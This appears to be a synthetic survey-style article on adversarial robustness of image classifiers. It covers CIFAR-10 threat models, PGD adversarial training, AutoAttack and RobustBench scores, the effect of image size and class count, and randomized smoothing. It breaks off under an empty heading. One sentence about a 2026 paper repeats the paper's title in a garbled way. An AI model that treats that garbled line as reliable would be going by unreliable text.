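# How far robustness results on CIFAR-10 carry over to larger image models, multimodal models and language models

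## What a CIFAR-10 robustness score measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone deliberately alters its input to cause an error. Researchers have measured it mostly on image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed list. An altered input that causes an error is called an adversarial example. The change is often too small for a person to notice, but a network that labelled the original picture a cat may label the altered copy a truck.

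Most published robustness scores come from CIFAR-10. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered the 186 robust models on the main public leaderboard. Of these, 118 classify images from CIFAR-10, 38 from its sister set CIFAR-100, and 30 from the much larger ImageNet. The systems that people now want to protect, such as chatbots that read photographs, take larger inputs than a CIFAR-10 classifier and answer in sentences. How much we can learn about them from a CIFAR-10 score depends on what the score measures and exactly what we infer from it.

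### The dataset

CIFAR-10, which dates from 2009, contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32×32 pixels, with 6,000 in each of ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Its makers took the pictures from the larger collection 80 Million Tiny Images and paid students to label them. Researchers train a network on 50,000 of the images and test it on the remaining 10,000. The network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly.

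Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. The dataset is popular in robustness research mainly because its images are very small by current standards, and training in this field takes many times more computation than usual.

### Threat models and budgets

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and may change. In the usual CIFAR-10 setting the attacker wants any wrong label and knows everything about the network, including its weights. The attacker may add a perturbation δ to the image x, provided that the size of δ stays within a perturbation budget ε. Two measures of size are common:

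- ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value, with ε = 8/255
- ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²), the Euclidean length of the whole change, with ε = 0.5

Both budgets assume pixel values rescaled from 0–255 to 0–1. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) took the budgets from earlier work, which had set them low enough that the true label should stay the same.

If one green value in a photograph of a cat is 120, the ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker set it anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can also change each of the other 3,071 values independently by up to 8 in either direction, as long as every value stays between 0 and 255. Each value then has up to 17 whole-number settings, which allows up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions of the photograph. The network is robust on this image only if it labels every version a cat.

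The ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation to 0.5, or 127.5 on the 0–255 scale. An attacker could use all of it on one value, raising it from 120 to 247, or spread it evenly and shift each of the 3,072 values by about 2.3. An ℓ∞ perturbation that uses its full allowance everywhere has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. In the model tables that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues distribute with the RobustBench software, the best CIFAR-10 score is 84.97% under the ℓ2 budget and 73.71% under the ℓ∞ budget. A robustness score is close to meaningless without its norm and ε. From here on, CIFAR-10 scores refer to ℓ∞ at 8/255 unless stated otherwise.

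Neither budget covers rotations or changes in colour balance. Croce and colleagues accept the criticism that small ℓp perturbations are too narrow, and call robustness to them necessary but not sufficient.

### Robust accuracy

For n test images xᵢ with correct labels yᵢ, and a classifier f that returns a label,

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and as 0 if it fails. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to clean accuracy.

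Computing robust accuracy exactly means accounting for every δ. Croce and colleagues point out that this is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers therefore attack each image and count it as robust if the attack fails. The resulting score is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images counted as robust.

Mathematical proofs can give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. One small five-layer network on RobustBench has a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within 0.4 points. The tradeoff is a clean accuracy of only 44.73%. For networks that weren't trained to be provably robust, the provable bound is often far below the real robustness, so the leaderboard ranks models by upper bounds.

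### Adversarial training

An ordinary network has no robustness at all by this measure. The undefended model on RobustBench labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0.0% after attack. The standard remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated against it as it trains. Madry and colleagues (2018) gave the method its usual form, a min-max problem:

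min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over training images, and f_θ for the network's class scores. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that perturbation.

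Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves the inner problem approximately. For the ℓ∞ budget the loop runs as follows:

1. Start from the training image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the network forward to get the loss, then backward to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step η in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters here.
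4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to its nearest edge.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, K.

Training then updates the weights using the altered image and its correct label. With a step size of 2/255, the green value of 120 might go to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth change in the same direction would take it to 130, and step 4 of the procedure would return it to 128.

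Each iteration of the loop takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as a step of ordinary training, so an adversarial training step with K = 10 takes about eleven times as much computation. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 takes little computation to begin with. ImageNet has more than a million training images, which researchers usually crop to 224×224 pixels, or 150,528 values per image. One pass through ImageNet therefore processes roughly a thousand times as many pixel values as one pass through CIFAR-10, and adversarial training then multiplies the computation by eleven. The exact ratio depends on the network design, but the gap is large enough to explain why most groups tried their ideas on CIFAR-10 first.

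Even on CIFAR-10, the leading entries now take a lot of compute to train. The network at the top of the leaderboard was trained on 300 million synthetic images in addition to the real training set, or 6,000 synthetic images for every real one.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If robust accuracy is an upper bound, a weak attack produces a high score for a fragile network. Until 2020 most authors chose and tuned their own attacks, which made their figures hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced this with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the user nothing to tune:

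- APGD-CE is PGD with a step size that adjusts itself, and it raises the cross-entropy loss, the usual training loss.
- APGD-DLR makes the same search with a loss built from differences between class scores, which still works when a network's scores are extremely large.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that carries the image across the boundary into another class.
- Square Attack ignores gradients, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help.

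Each attack runs only on images that the model still classifies correctly after the earlier attacks. The second and third attacks target nine wrong classes in turn. Every gradient-based run takes 100 iterations, so an image that withstands all the attacks has been through 1,900 iterations of gradient-based search and 5,000 random queries. Nine targets cover every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

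RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on this test. Its maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted models and invite others to try stronger attacks, especially where the software flags a result as possibly unreliable. The table lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known robust accuracy", which is the lowest accuracy found by any evaluation and determines the ranking. Croce and colleagues exclude networks whose gradients are zero, whose output is random, or which solve an optimisation problem for every input. Such designs often defeat standard attacks by hiding the gradients those attacks follow, known as gradient masking, without making the network much more robust.

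Small departures from the protocol shift the score. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026)

 tested networks on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and left out FAB, and its figures came out about half a point above the leaderboard's.

### The current best score

In April 2026, the top-ranked network on RobustBench was a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, it labels 9,368 correctly before the attack and 7,371 after it. Madry and colleagues' 2018 network has 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy in the same ranking, so robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in six years.

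Bunzel gives a higher figure for the most robust model, 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust. That model is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. The 75.28% comes from AutoAttack alone. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the add-on, lowered the robust score to 73.10%. This is slightly below the 73.71% that the same network scores without MeanSparse, so 73.71% remains the best score.

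With 10,000 test images, a score near 74% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.9 points from the random choice of images alone. A comparison of two networks on the same images is more precise than that margin suggests, but a lead of half a point is still weak evidence for a general conclusion.

### ImageNet, the first step up

The version of ImageNet that robustness researchers use has more than a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The originals average 469×387 pixels, and most networks receive a 224×224 crop. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, so an attack may change a pixel value of 120 only to a value between 116 and 124.

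The best ImageNet entry in the tables of Croce and colleagues has 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. The gap between that robust accuracy and the 73.71% on CIFAR-10 has no clear meaning, because the two tests differ in image size, number of classes and perturbation budget. The ImageNet leader is also a different kind of network, a large vision transformer called Swin-L, while most of the top CIFAR-10 entries are convolutional networks from the WideResNet family.

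### Four kinds of claim

People who extend a CIFAR-10 result to another system may mean different things. The most literal meaning is a score claim, that robust accuracy will be about the same in both settings. CIFAR-100 is a mild test of this claim because it has the same image size and budget as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes instead of ten, with 600 images each. Five of the ten best CIFAR-10 entries have a CIFAR-100 counterpart with the same architecture. Two come from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and one from *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2024). The other two, MixedNUTS and adaptive smoothing, combine a robust network with an ordinary one. The CIFAR-100 leader's score comes from RobustBench, and the rest come from the tables of Croce and colleagues.

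| Entry | CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | CIFAR-100 robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better Diffusion Models, WideResNet-70-16 | 70.69% | 42.66% |
| MixedNUTS | 69.71% | 41.80% |
| Adaptive smoothing | 68.06% | 38.72% |
| Decoupled Kullback-Leibler, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.73% | 39.18% |
| Better Diffusion Models, WideResNet-28-10 | 67.31% | 38.77% |

Every score drops by 28 or 29 points at the first change of dataset, so the claim that the scores carry over fails here. Only a new measurement in the new setting could have supported it.

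The order of the entries changes much less. Four of the five stay in the same order, and adaptive smoothing falls from third to last by less than half a point. This is evidence that methods keep their order from one setting to another. To test this, researchers need the same methods, at comparable network sizes, in both settings.

The leaderboard rarely lists the same architecture on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. None of the ten best CIFAR-10 entries appears on the ImageNet table with the same architecture. RaWideResNet ranks fourth on CIFAR-10 and seventeenth on ImageNet, but these ranks are hard to compare because its ImageNet version is a different, narrower network and competes against large transformers that nobody entered on CIFAR-10. Lower down, three sizes of XCiT, a vision transformer, appear on both tables. From largest to smallest, they score 57.58%, 57.27% and 56.14% on CIFAR-10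 and 47.60%, 45.24% and 41.78% on ImageNet. The order is the same on both, though this is an easy test because the models are three sizes of one design.

An effect claim requires only that a method that helps in one setting also helps in another. Testing it means comparing results with and without the method in the new setting. Adversarial training passes this test on ImageNet, where a standard ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, has 0.00% robust accuracy and an adversarially trained one from the Robustness library (2019) has 29.22%. The same library's ResNet-50 reaches 49.25% on CIFAR-10, so the benefit carried over even though the score was lower. A method can also help in both settings but rank lower in the new one if other methods benefit more from the change of setting.

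The fourth kind, an explanation claim, is that what makes a network vulnerable in one setting also makes it vulnerable in another. For example, if an experiment traced the errors of CIFAR-10 networks to faint patterns that predict the label but that people overlook, someone might attribute a language model's failures to similar patterns. Scores can't settle whether the cause is the same, however many datasets they cover, because adversarial training could help in two settings for different reasons. Researchers would have to find the suspected cause in the language model, remove or weaken it, and check whether attacks succeed less often. Even if the explanation is correct, the CIFAR-10 remedy could fail for language models, for instance because training against every relevant change to a text would take too much computation.

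## Image size, perturbation budget and number of classes

The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet leaderboards use different image sizes, perturbation budgets and numbers of classes, and each affects robust accuracy differently.

### What each budget allows

An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many input values as a CIFAR-10 image, 150,528 against 3,072. If d is the number of values, the longest perturbation inside an ℓ∞ budget of ε has a Euclidean length of

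√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

The maximum L2 length of a perturbation is the per-value limit times the square root of the number of values in the image. This is 0.0314 × 55.4, or about 1.74, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 0.0157 × 388, or about 6.09, on ImageNet at 4/255. The ImageNet attacker can change each value only half as much, but the whole perturbation can be 3.5 times as long.

Whether the extra length helps the attacker depends on how the network combines its inputs. Consider a simple classifier that multiplies each value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and picks a class according to the total. An ℓ∞ attacker moves each value by ε in whichever direction does harm, so the total shifts by ε Σ|wᵢ|. If the classifier takes a plain average, every weight is 1/d and the total shifts by ε, whatever the image size. The ImageNet budget then shifts the total half as far as the CIFAR-10 budget.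 If each weight is instead 1/√d in size, some positive and some negative, the total shifts by ε√d, which is 3.5 times as far under the ImageNet budget. With the same ε on both datasets, this second classifier's total would shift seven times as far on ImageNet, so the tests still wouldn't be equally hard.

With the ℓ2 norm, keeping ε fixed makes the attacker weaker on each value as images grow. A budget of 0.5, spread evenly, shifts each ImageNet value by only 0.33 on the 0–255 scale, against 2.3 on CIFAR-10. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, suggest scaling the budget with the image:

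ε_p = ε∞ · d^(1/p)

For the ℓ2 norm, p is 2 and the budget grows with √d, so a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to 3.5 on ImageNet. This keeps the ratio of the perturbation's length to the image's length constant, and that ratio is a rough measure of how visible the change is. For the ℓ∞ norm, the rule keeps ε the same at every image size, but the two leaderboards use different values.

### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

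Researchers have disagreed over whether large images are harder to defend because of the networks or because of the data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the networks. A small ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values, one for each input. Before training, engineers usually draw a neuron's weights at random with a variance proportional to 1/d, where d is its number of inputs, so that signals stay about the same size from layer to layer. For a single neuron connected to every pixel, a typical gradient value is then about 1/√d. The d absolute values add up to about √d, so the increase in loss grows as ε√d, as in the second toy classifier.

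Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that deep networks of fully connected or convolutional layers behave the same way at the start of training. The proof doesn't cover trained weights or residual connections, which the WideResNets at the top of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard use. They therefore tested trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. All the networks had the same number of parameters.

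Enlarging the pictures added no information, and clean accuracy was about the same at every size, but vulnerability still grew with √d. Adversarial training slowed this growth, and strong enough training eliminated it, though clean accuracy began to fall at about that strength. At a given clean accuracy, the adversarially trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four sizes. The test used a very weak attack, 0.08% of the pixel range (about 0.2/255), so it doesn't show what happens at 8/255.

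Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, put the weight on the data instead. They treat every possible image as a point in a cube with one dimension per input value, and reason as follows for the ℓ2 norm:

1. A classifier cuts the cube into regions, one per class. Choose a class whose region fills at most half the cube, so that the other regions together fill at least half.
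2. Widen those other regions by ε in every direction. A geometric theorem, an isoperimetric inequality, guarantees that they now cover nearly the whole cube, whatever their shape.
3. An image of the chosen class is safe only if it lies in the small remainder. Any other image is already misclassified or is within ε of a wrong label.
4. If the images of the class are nowhere packed more than U times as densely as a uniform spread, the chance of drawing a safe one is at most U times the volume of the remainder.

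The probability that an image is misclassified or open to attack is therefore at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The formula includes a correction from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which found a misprint in the published theorem. If images are spread uniformly, U is 1, and perturbations of length up to 0.5 put at least 85% of them at risk. With lengths up to 1.74, at most seven in a million would be safe. The number of dimensions doesn't appear in the formula, but it matters because a fixed change per value adds up to a longer perturbation in a larger image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) describes similar theorems for spheres and balls, where any division into a few sizeable regions leaves most points close to a border.

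Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so photographs are far from uniformly distributed. They fill a minute part of the cube, which makes U enormous. The guarantee can then fall below zero and become meaningless. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data, rather than its dimension, is the main cause of vulnerability.

To separate the effect of image size from that of content, they enlarged handwritten digits by repeating each pixel in a b×b block. This multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two images by b. A classifier could average each block back to one pixel and then apply the best small-image classifier. It would then withstand perturbations b times as large in ℓ2 norm, or the same change per pixel value as before. Enlarging images this way therefore can't reduce the best achievable robustness.

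The two enlargement results are compatible. A network could ignore the copied pixels, but ordinary training doesn't produce a network that does, so the extra inputs provide more ways to attack it. Adversarial training pushes the network back towards the averaging solution.

Real high-resolution photographs also contain detail that small ones lack, which can help an adversarially trained network even though larger images can make an undefended one more vulnerable. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues built a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet pictures at 256 pixels and shrank them. Vulnerability again grew with image size, but adversarially trained networks reached much better combinations of accuracy and robustness on the original pictures than on the shrunken ones.

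Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) provide a useful check on the √d prediction in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, although they had another purpose. They trained undefended WideResNet-28-10 networks to classify celebrity photographs into four hair-colour classes at 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, and attacked them with AutoAttack at several ℓ∞ budgets. The table gives the attack's success rate.

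| Budget | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 10.91% | 28.14% | 61.98% |
| 1/255 | 27.70% | 69.94% | 98.02% |
| 2/255 | 68.26% | 99.31% | 100.0% |
| 4/255 | 99.43% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

Doubling the side of the image also doubles √d, so if ε√d determines success, it should have the same effect as doubling the budget, and it very nearly does. The attack succeeds on 27.70% of images at 32 pixels and a budget of 1/255, and on 28.14% at 64 pixels and half that budget. At the next larger value of ε√d, three combinations of size and budget give success rates of 68.26%, 69.94% and 61.98%. This is fairly strong support for the √d rule in undefended networks, and it uses downsized photographs rather than images enlarged by copying pixels, but it comes from one architecture and one easy task.

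Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest test, with 192 networks. They shrank photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food and AI-generated pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side, and trained separate networks for each size. They tested each of four architectures with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression and with denoising. For each network, they found the mean squared change in pixel values that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly.

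An image 400 pixels a side has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels a side. If image size made no difference, the mean squared change needed to fool a network would be the same at both sizes. If vulnerability grew exactly as √d, where d is the number of values, the change needed would fall 39-fold. On the food photographs it fell 28-fold for an undefended MobileNet, about 8-fold for an undefended ResNet-50 and 5.6-fold for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the most robust network on that dataset at every size. The Euclidean length of the perturbation that fools the adversarially trained network rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. With larger images, this network is therefore more robust if we measure the whole perturbation and less robust if we measure the change per value.

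For the AI-generated pictures, the task was to identify which of ten image generators had made each one. The required squared change fell 235-fold for the adversarially trained ResNet-50, far more than √d would predict. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that size matters more when a task depends on weak cues. Adversarial training had removed the size effect for the enlarged CIFAR-10 images but didn't for these pictures, perhaps because real detail, unlike copied pixels, gives a network new things to rely on. The researchers used only PGD-based ℓ2 attacks, and their adversarial training had no fixed budget, so the results don't translate directly into leaderboard scores.

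The same experiments weaken the geometric explanation. To estimate how much of the cube a class fills, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues drew a box around its images and flipped, rotated and otherwise altered copies of them, and wrote the box's volume as exp(−λd). For the seed photographs, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 pixels. Even the smaller value implies that the images are packed about 10¹⁰⁶⁷ times as densely as if they were spread uniformly through the cube. With images this concentrated, the theorem guarantees nothing at the perturbation sizes that fooled the networks. Adversarial examples still became easier to make, and the study did not determine how much of this was due to the images and how much to the networks.

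Image content affects robustness even when image size is fixed. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio (2021), in *The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness*, enlarged the MNIST digits to 32×32 colour images to match CIFAR-10 in size; both datasets already had ten classes. They trained three architectures on each dataset, with 20 pairs of networks per architecture starting from the same random weights. After a one-step gradient attack, the CIFAR-10 networks lost a larger share of their accuracy than the MNIST networks. The team then blended each digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph and trained some networks to name the digit and others the object. The two groups differed in robustness even though they were trained on the same kind of images, so the task matters too. At least for undefended networks like these, image size alone doesn't determine robustness.

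### Detecting attacks at larger sizes

Lorenz and colleagues mainly studied whether the attacks could be detected. They used a detector that measures the strength of coarse and fine wave patterns in an image with a Fourier transform. Adversarial perturbations leave traces at particular frequencies, and a random forest, a standard classifier, learns to recognise them. They counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the network and escaped the detector.

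AutoAttack at 8/255 succeeded in this sense on 11.00% of ImageNet images shrunk to 32 pixels, 4.33% at 64 pixels and 0.67% at 128 pixels. The success rate of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works, fell only from 48.33% to 41.33%. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that the standard CIFAR-10 test uses unrealistically strong perturbations and that its results may not generalise to larger images.

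That conclusion depends heavily on the perturbation budget. The networks were undefended, so 8/255 was far more than the attacker needed. At 0.5/255, AutoAttack still fooled more than 92% of the ImageNet classifications at every image size. Between 43% and 54% of attacks both worked and escaped detection, and this share did not fall steadily as the images grew. The attacks were also not designed to avoid the detector, as they would be if the attacker knew about it. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector's published scores imply that it flagged about a third of the clean ones. A second version, which also used the network's internal signals, was much more accurate, but it caught nearly every attack at all three sizes and so showed no clear effect of resolution.

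### Provable guarantees in high dimensions

Attacks give only an upper bound on robustness, so the effect of image size on provable guarantees is a separate matter. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the standard analysis of a method that works on large networks. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. If p_A is the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

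R = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can change the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

The formula follows from the overlap between two clouds of noise. A perturbation of length r moves the centre of the cloud by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case for the defender, the border between the classes is a plane perpendicular to that movement. The move then lowers Φ⁻¹(p_A) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p_B) by the same amount, so the two are equal at r = R. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.58.

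The formula for the certified radius doesn't include the number of input values, and ℓ2 guarantees have carried over to ImageNet quite well. At a radius of 0.5, Cohen and colleagues certified 43% of CIFAR-10 test images and 49% of the ImageNet images they tested, even though ImageNet has 49 times as many input values and 100 times as many classes. One reason is that a large picture of a dog remains recognisable under noise that would hide the dog in a 32×32 picture. But this comparison has the same flaw as the previous one, because a perturbation of length 0.5 is a much smaller change per value on ImageNet.

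An ℓ2 guarantee of radius 0.5 is far too small to cover the usual ℓ∞ budgets on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Covering every perturbation in those budgets requires a radius of at least ε√d, which is 1.74 on CIFAR-10 and 6.09 on ImageNet.

Adding more noise extends the certified radius but obscures the image. Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the method estimates it from a sample, typically of 100,000 noisy copies. Even if all the copies receive the same label, the largest radius the method can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. A radius of 6.09 therefore requires a σ of at least 1.6, when pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The CIFAR-10 radius of 1.74 requires a σ of at least about 0.46.

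Other kinds of noise can't avoid the problem. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proved that any noise that certifies an ℓ∞ budget of ε must have a typical size per pixel that grows in proportion to ε√d. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) showed that, for a broad family of distributions with independent noise on each pixel, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks as 1/√d, which is a factor of seven from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

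These theorems limit what smoothing can prove. They don't show that large networks lack ℓ∞ robustness. An adversarially trained ImageNet network may resist every known attack at 4/255 on an image for which smoothing certifies nothing close to that budget. But a certified ℓ∞ result on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that the same method will give a useful guarantee on ImageNet.

### Ten classes and a hundred

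CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 mainly in its number of classes, so comparing the two comes closest to isolating the effect of class count. Bunzel gives average accuracies for the robust models on each leaderboard. The last column adds the ratio of the two averages.

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Robust ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 61% |
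| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 48% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 64% |

Mean robust accuracy is 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. The averages cover different sets of models, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but the five matched entries compared earlier lost even more. Some of the loss comes from the greater difficulty of choosing among a hundred labels, which also lowers clean accuracy. The rest comes from attacks doing more damage. Of the images that an average model classifies correctly, it still classifies about 61% correctly under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100.

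This is partly a matter of logic, because merging classes can only raise a network's robust accuracy or leave it unchanged. CIFAR-100, for example, arranges its classes in 20 groups of five, one of which consists of maple, oak, palm, pine and willow trees. If a network correctly answers "maple" for every permitted version of a picture, it would still be right every time if the five classes were merged into "tree". A perturbation that changes its answer from "maple" to "oak" would no longer count as an error.

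Some of the robustness lost on CIFAR-100 may come from having fewer examples of each class rather than from the larger number of classes, since CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000. Undefended networks show a similar pattern. In experiments by Lorenz and colleagues, AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 succeeded on 56.39% of CIFAR-10 images and 73.65% of CIFAR-100 images. It succeeded on 99.67% of ImageNet images shrunk to the same 32×32 size, with 1,000 classes, though the photographs also differ from those in the CIFAR datasets.

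Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the geometric theorem to attacks that aim for one particular wrong label. The extra length that such an attack needs is about √(ln(1/V)/π), where V is the share of the cube that the smallest class region fills. For equal regions, it grows very slowly with the number of classes, from 0.86 with ten to 1.21 with a hundred and 1.48 with a thousand. The theorem again assumes that images are spread evenly, which is not true of photographs. In the experiments, aiming at a particular class did take larger perturbations, but the difference in mean squared change shrank as image size increased.

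The number of classes alone does not explain the ImageNet row in the table. ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100, yet its average robust accuracy is almost 15 points higher. A smaller perturbation budget per value, more training images, more detail and larger networks could all contribute. The loss of clean accuracy follows the same order, so the number of classes alone predicts it poorly too. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, Bunzel's robust models lose 7.59 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 17.47 on CIFAR-100 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

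### Label errors and the human ceiling

Even a perfect classifier would score below 100% if some test labels were wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to pick out suspicious labels and paid people to check them. They found errors in at least 0.54% of CIFAR-10 test labels, 5.85% of CIFAR-100 test labels and 5.83% of ImageNet validation labels. A perfect classifier would therefore score about 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 94% on the other two, with or without an attack. Label errors could account for at most about five of the 21 points between the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 averages, and they can't explain why robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has stopped near 74%.

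In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues, whose network holds the record on CIFAR-10, looked for other limits. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data, then fitted scaling laws, which are formulas that predict robustness from these factors. The formulas showed that earlier record holders had used more computation than their robustness required. By following them, the team passed the previous record with 20% less computation in training and 70% less in use. Larger networks then raised the record to about 74% robust accuracy. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off near 90%.

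Bartoldson and colleagues then ran a small study in which people classified images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. From the answers, the team estimated that human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered images no longer looked like their original class. The standard budget is supposed to leave the true label unchanged, but on a 32×32 image a shift of 8/255 in every value can change what a person sees. If the estimate is right, the record of 73.71%, which is about 26 points below 100%, is only about 16 points below the useful maximum.

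This ceiling applies to one image size and one perturbation budget. On ImageNet, attackers can change each pixel value only half as much and objects cover many more pixels, so people might recognise nearly all the attacked pictures, although ImageNet has more wrong labels and many similar classes. The predicted plateau also comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, so researchers would have to train a new series of networks and repeat the human study to predict a limit for ImageNet.

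A human ceiling near the predicted machine ceiling might suggest that robust networks come to see images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested that idea on ImageNet in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of four adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed. For example, one might answer "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

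The four classifiers each agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make two of them disagree. The average had to be about 50%, because a person who agreed with one network in a pair disagreed with the other. An individual network could still have scored much higher, and simulations showed that one that classified pictures as the participants did would have reached about 86%. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, agreement ranged only from 45.3% to 54.5%.

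The more informative comparison is with 17 other robust models from RobustBench that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants noticeably more often.

These pictures lie outside any perturbation budget, whereas those in Bartoldson and colleagues' study are slightly altered photographs. Adversarial training requires a stable answer in a small neighbourhood around each training photograph and leaves the rest of the image space almost unconstrained. The disagreement is therefore not a failure of robustness at 4/255, as Reznik and colleagues point out, but it does mean that a higher robustness score on ImageNet is no evidence that a network's boundary between a lion and a race car matches people's.

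## Training methods and architectures at ImageNet scale

Researchers developed most refinements of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using ResNet and WideResNet convolutional networks. Testing whether those refinements also help on ImageNet, and whether the same architectures still perform best there, takes a lot of compute. Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) used about 20,000 GPU-hours for their tests in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

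### A recipe for ImageNet

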